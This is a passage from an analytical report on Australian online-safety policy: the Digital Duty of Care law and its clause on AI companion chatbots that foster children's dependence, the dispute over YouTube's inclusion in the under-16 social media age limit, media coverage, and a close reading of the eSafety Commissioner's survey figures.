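This is much closer than the codes are to what Inman Grant said about engineered attachment. Prime Minister Albanese made a similar case the night before the vote. Bot Mutiny reports that he said stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament. Earlier in the year, Fraser and colleagues had argued that companion providers should have a general duty of care, partly because users can become dependent over many conversations without any single message breaking a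 content rule.

The wording may be hard to apply for the same reason. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot encouraged dependence, and that the dependence was "in place of" human relationships. Fraser and colleagues found that companions often supplement people's relationships instead of replacing them, and that researchers haven't settled how often true dependence occurs. A regulator might find it easier to prove that a chatbot pressed children to keep talking, or told them that nobody else understood them, than to prove how this affected a particular child.

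Enforcement could also hurt children who are already attached to a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues report that some users reacted with distress when Replika tried to reduce overdependence, and they recommend gradual changes with adequate notice.

### The free-speech objection and the final vote

The Coalition, the conservative opposition, objected to the whole duty of care. In the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill* (2026), it said the draft gave politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech", had too few safeguards for journalism and left too much power with the Communications Minister. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Senator Sarah Henderson, the Coalition's communications spokesperson, later criticised the bill's "undefined concepts of harm". TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots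 that create 'emotional intimacy'* also reports that critics alleged an "Orwellian" system of censorship.

These objections are stronger against general rules on what people may post than against the chatbot clause, which concerns how a product treats children. The clause could still affect adults if companies respond by checking everyone's age or making their chatbots more reserved for all users. In *Digital duty of care* (2026), the law firm Mallesons also identified a possible chilling effect on expression and practical problems in treating users differently by age.

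Communications Minister Anika Wells answered that the law was about protecting children, not "expressing an opinion", according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). But she was defending its provisions on content that promotes hatred of women, and didn't address chatbots.

Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026, after Labor made a deal with the Greens. According to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, the law covers AI chatbot providers, which will have specific obligations to protect under-18s from harmful material. The emotional-intimacy clause is probably in the final Act, because the government had supported it and the reported deal mainly added measures to the bill. But the reports by So and Information Age don't mention the clause. It is also unclear when the new duty will take effect.

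The duty will eventually replace the industry codes Inman Grant relied on in her speech. Information Age reports that the new law sets a maximum fine of $109 million or up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and lets people sue for damages, including for harm from AI services. That could allow an Australian family to sue a companion company without waiting for eSafety to act.

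## How did the media and the technology companies respond?

Most journalists treated the address as a story about YouTube. Inman Grant had advised the government not to exempt the site from the minimum-age law, and YouTube objected the same day. Her warning about AI companions received much less attention. In July the government followed her advice on YouTube, although one of the figures in her speech overstated what her survey had found.

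### What the reports covered

Of eight written reports published that week, three didn't mention AI. One was a Reuters story about the "barbs" that the regulator and YouTube had exchanged, which The Express Tribune published as *YouTube fights against Aussie teen ban* (2025). The other two, Barrett's *YouTube hits back at eSafety Commissioner's call for Under 16 ban* (2025) and Buckley's *YouTube says ‘logged-out’ use among kids would override guardrails*, covered a later statement from YouTube, so AI companions were less relevant to them.

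Two reports discussed AI only as a way to enforce the age limit by estimating users' ages: AAP's story, published by Michael West Media as *YouTube in frame for youth ban after safety spin claims* (2025), and Muscat's *eSafety commissioner wants YouTube included in children social media ban* (2025). The AAP story's only reference to Inman Grant's warning was a photo caption saying that she had "warned of the harms of artificial intelligence".

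SBS listed generative AI last among its five takeaways from the speech. It quoted Inman Grant on emotional attachment and on suicides overseas, but left out her account of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with AI companions. EducationHQ's *All kinds of harm* led with YouTube and reported her warning about AI companions further down.

Tama Leaver of Curtin University gave AI more prominence in an article that several sites republished under different headlines. Startup Daily's headline, which begins *While everyone argues over adding YouTube to Australia's u16 social media ban*, calls AI the "elephant in the room". *Why the eSafety boss wants YouTube included in the social media ban* mentions AI only in the line below the headline, and *Australian government urged to ban YouTube for kids* mentions it in neither the headline nor that line.

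News outlets had good reasons to lead with YouTube. The minister had yet to decide on its exemption, and AI companions were only a small part of the speech. Inman Grant had also talked about YouTube on ABC Radio that morning. At the Press Club she said that any platform claiming to be absolutely safe was "absolutely spinning words", and AAP based its headline on the remark.

The reports by AAP, Reuters and SBS, and Muscat's in AdNews, didn't mention Inman Grant's claim that children as young as 10 were talking to sexualised chatbots. A limited search found no AI company or industry body that answered her claims about companions at the time. eSafety didn't send transparency notices to four companion companies until October.

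### Why she opposed an exemption for YouTube

Inman Grant advised the minister to remove YouTube from the draft exemptions, mainly because children were encountering harm there and because exempting a platform by name would depend on how it worked at one moment. eSafety cited a New York Times report of 9 June 2025 that YouTube had loosened its moderation of videos. She preferred to exempt classes of service that met criteria, as the draft rules already did for messaging and games.

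The advice also noted that YouTube used autoplay, endless feeds, algorithmic recommendations and short videos, much like TikTok and Instagram, which the government intended to cover. Research by the Black Dog Institute had linked more hours on YouTube with more symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia. But this doesn't show that YouTube caused the symptoms, since a child who can't sleep may watch more videos.

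YouTube's competitors, which had an obvious commercial interest, had been making a similar argument for months. The University of Sydney's *Should YouTube be exempt from the social media ban?* (2025) reports that Meta and TikTok criticised the exemption and pointed to research showing that YouTube was the most popular platform among young people. Experts in that February article nevertheless thought the government was right to let children keep watching YouTube, even though it hosted "a lot of garbage". Panichi (2025), in *Include YouTube in under-16 social-media ban, Australian watchdog says*, reports that Inman Grant also warned of possible challenges from platforms offering similar services if the exemption stayed.

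### YouTube's case

Lord (2025), who handled public policy for YouTube in Australia and New Zealand, set out the company's case on the day of the speech in *eSafety’s advice ignores Australian families, teachers, broad community sentiment*. Lord said that YouTube was a video-sharing platform with a library of free, high-quality content, not a social media platform, and that people increasingly watched it on television screens.

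In a 2024 survey that Lord cited, 84% of Australian teachers used YouTube in class at least once a month. In the government's research, 68.5% of parents and 85% of children considered YouTube appropriate for those aged 15 and under. Lord contrasted these results with attitudes to TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat.

Lord also called the Commissioner's advice "inconsistent and contradictory". Lord wrote that Parliament had passed the law on the understanding that YouTube would be exempt, and that Inman Grant had previously raised concerns that the ban "may limit young people's access to critical support".

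The teachers' figure shows that YouTube is useful in class, but the law doesn't stop a teacher from playing a video. The parents' figure shows what they think of the site, which may differ from what their children have seen there. Calling YouTube a video service doesn't settle its legal position, because the law can cover a service even if social interaction is only one of its significant purposes.

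The complaint about the exemption is stronger, because the government had promised the exemption and was now considering withdrawing it. But Inman Grant had not made that promise, and the law required the minister to seek her advice. Her earlier concern about access to support applied to the age limit as a whole, so she could still hold it and believe that the limit should cover YouTube too if it went ahead.

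### Would children be safer logged out?

On 26 June eSafety published a statement "correcting mistaken claims" about the advice. The law would stop under-16s from having their own YouTube accounts, but they could still watch videos through school links or while logged out. Teachers could continue to show school-approved videos from their own accounts.

YouTube replied late that day, according to Buckley. Lord said that watching while logged out deprived children of "age-appropriate experiences and additional safety guardrails". Barrett reports that YouTube said it gave users under 18 protections including private uploads by default, reminders to take a break or go to bed, a block on personalised advertising, and limits on repeated recommendations of some sensitive videos, such as those that idealise certain body types.

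eSafety had already conceded part of this point in its written advice. Parents can set viewing restrictions through a supervised account, but only while the child is logged in, so the advice described the safety effects of including YouTube as "likely to be mixed". YouTube also restricts some content and features for people who are logged out. Neither side offered figures on whether children see more harmful videos with an account or without one, so the exchange didn't show which arrangement was safer.

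### The "almost 4 in 10" figure

Inman Grant told the Press Club that "almost 4 in 10 children" had reported exposure to content associated with harm on YouTube. She was more precise in her written advice, reporting that 37% of a subset of children who had seen or heard potentially harmful content online said their "most recent or impactful experience" of it was on YouTube. Since 71% of the children aged 10 to 15 had encountered such content, the 37% corresponds to roughly 26% of all those surveyed (0.37 × 0.71 ≈ 0.26).

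But the share of children who had ever seen such content on YouTube could be higher than 26%. eSafety's *How common is exposure to content associated with harm among children* asked children only where they had last seen the content. If a child had often seen fight videos on YouTube but saw the latest one on TikTok, the answer counted towards TikTok.

In a group of 100 children, about 71 would have seen harmful content somewhere, including 26 who last saw it on YouTube. If a quarter of the other 45 had seen some on YouTube earlier, the total would be about 37, and her statement would be correct. The true figure could be higher, but answers about only the most recent occasion aren't enough to determine it.

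The calculation also relies on a fairly small group of children. To avoid tiring them, the researchers asked each child follow-up questions about only one type of bad experience, according to eSafety's *Keeping kids safe online* (2025). A child who had been bullied and had seen violent videos might therefore have answered follow-up questions only about the bullying.

In the full survey of children aged 10 to 17, about 2,550 had seen content associated with harm, but only 743 answered follow-up questions about it. The 37% figure is for the 10- to 15-year-olds among those 743. The 26% estimate assumes that their answers were typical of all 10- to 15-year-olds who had seen such content.

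Biometric Update's *Survey data backs up eSafety advice to deny YouTube age check exemption* repeats the Guardian's figures of 46% for children aged 10 to 12 and 27% for those aged 13 to 15, and presents them as the chances of seeing harmful content on YouTube. If they have the same base as the 37%, they equal about 29% and 21% of all children in each age group. The gap between the age groups would be smaller among all children because more of the older children had seen harmful content somewhere.

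None of this shows that YouTube is more dangerous than other platforms per hour of use. In the survey, 76% of children aged 10 to 15 had used YouTube, more than any other platform, and its lead was especially large among those aged 10 to 12. Even if every platform were equally risky, children would probably name YouTube most often.

Several reporters used the looser version of the YouTube figure. Reuters wrote that 37% of children aged 10 to 15 had reported seeing harmful content on YouTube. Cyber Daily's *eSafety Commissioner pushes for YouTube to be included in social media ban* repeated both this claim and Reuters' mistake of placing the Press Club in Sydney. Muscat confused two other figures, reporting that 75% of children had encountered harmful content. That was the share of exposed children who had last seen it on social media. AAP avoided the problem by saying only that YouTube was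 the most-cited platform. The written advice gave the minister the more precise wording.

### Privacy and the deadline

Inman Grant said in the speech that protecting privacy and safety "need not be mutually exclusive". The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, would enforce the law's privacy provisions. Inman Grant said platforms could find under-16s without verifying everyone's age, and that at least one major platform had already done so. She cited the government trial's preliminary finding that age assurance could be "private, robust and effective".

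Speaking to SBS, Lizzie O'Shea, the founder and chair of Digital Rights Watch, questioned whether any technology could carry out age assurance without acquiring "huge amounts of information". O'Shea said many Australians instinctively supported the ban but also had strong concerns about privacy and security.

Inman Grant's approach may reduce the need for identity documents without removing the privacy problem. To infer ages from behaviour, a platform has to analyse how children, and possibly adults, use it. Age estimation is also imprecise. Biometric Update's *No carveout for YouTube in age check law, advises eSafety Australia* quotes an ABC report that the technology could place people within an 18-month range in only 85% of cases.

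The Age Verification Providers Association said this was no surprise and acknowledged that age estimation was not ideal for deciding whether someone had just turned 16. Platforms may therefore ask people close to that age for stronger proof, such as an identity document, and those people would give up the most privacy.

Other critics focused on the timetable. Melissa McIntosh, the opposition's communications spokeswoman, told AAP it was disappointing that the government was only now getting the Commissioner's advice, six months before the deadline. Biometric Update cites a Guardian report that several platforms had privately complained of having too little information about their obligations. An ABC piece described the law as "a huge, unwieldy scheme" and asked why the government hadn't moved the deadline. These criticisms were mainly about the government's handling of the law, and none concerned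 AI companions.

### The government's decision

YouTube continued to campaign for the exemption. According to Biometric Update, the company warned its video creators that the law "could affect how your work is valued and viewed" and would suggest that YouTube wasn't safe for younger Australians.

On 30 July 2025 the government decided to include YouTube in the age limit, following eSafety's advice. In RMIT's *Harmful content outweighs educational content*, Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, agreed that YouTube contained significant material unsuitable for children. But Given said the decision showed how hard it was to impose a blanket ban on social media platforms. Given wanted the government to return to its proposed digital duty of care legislation, because harmful content was "at the root of the problem".
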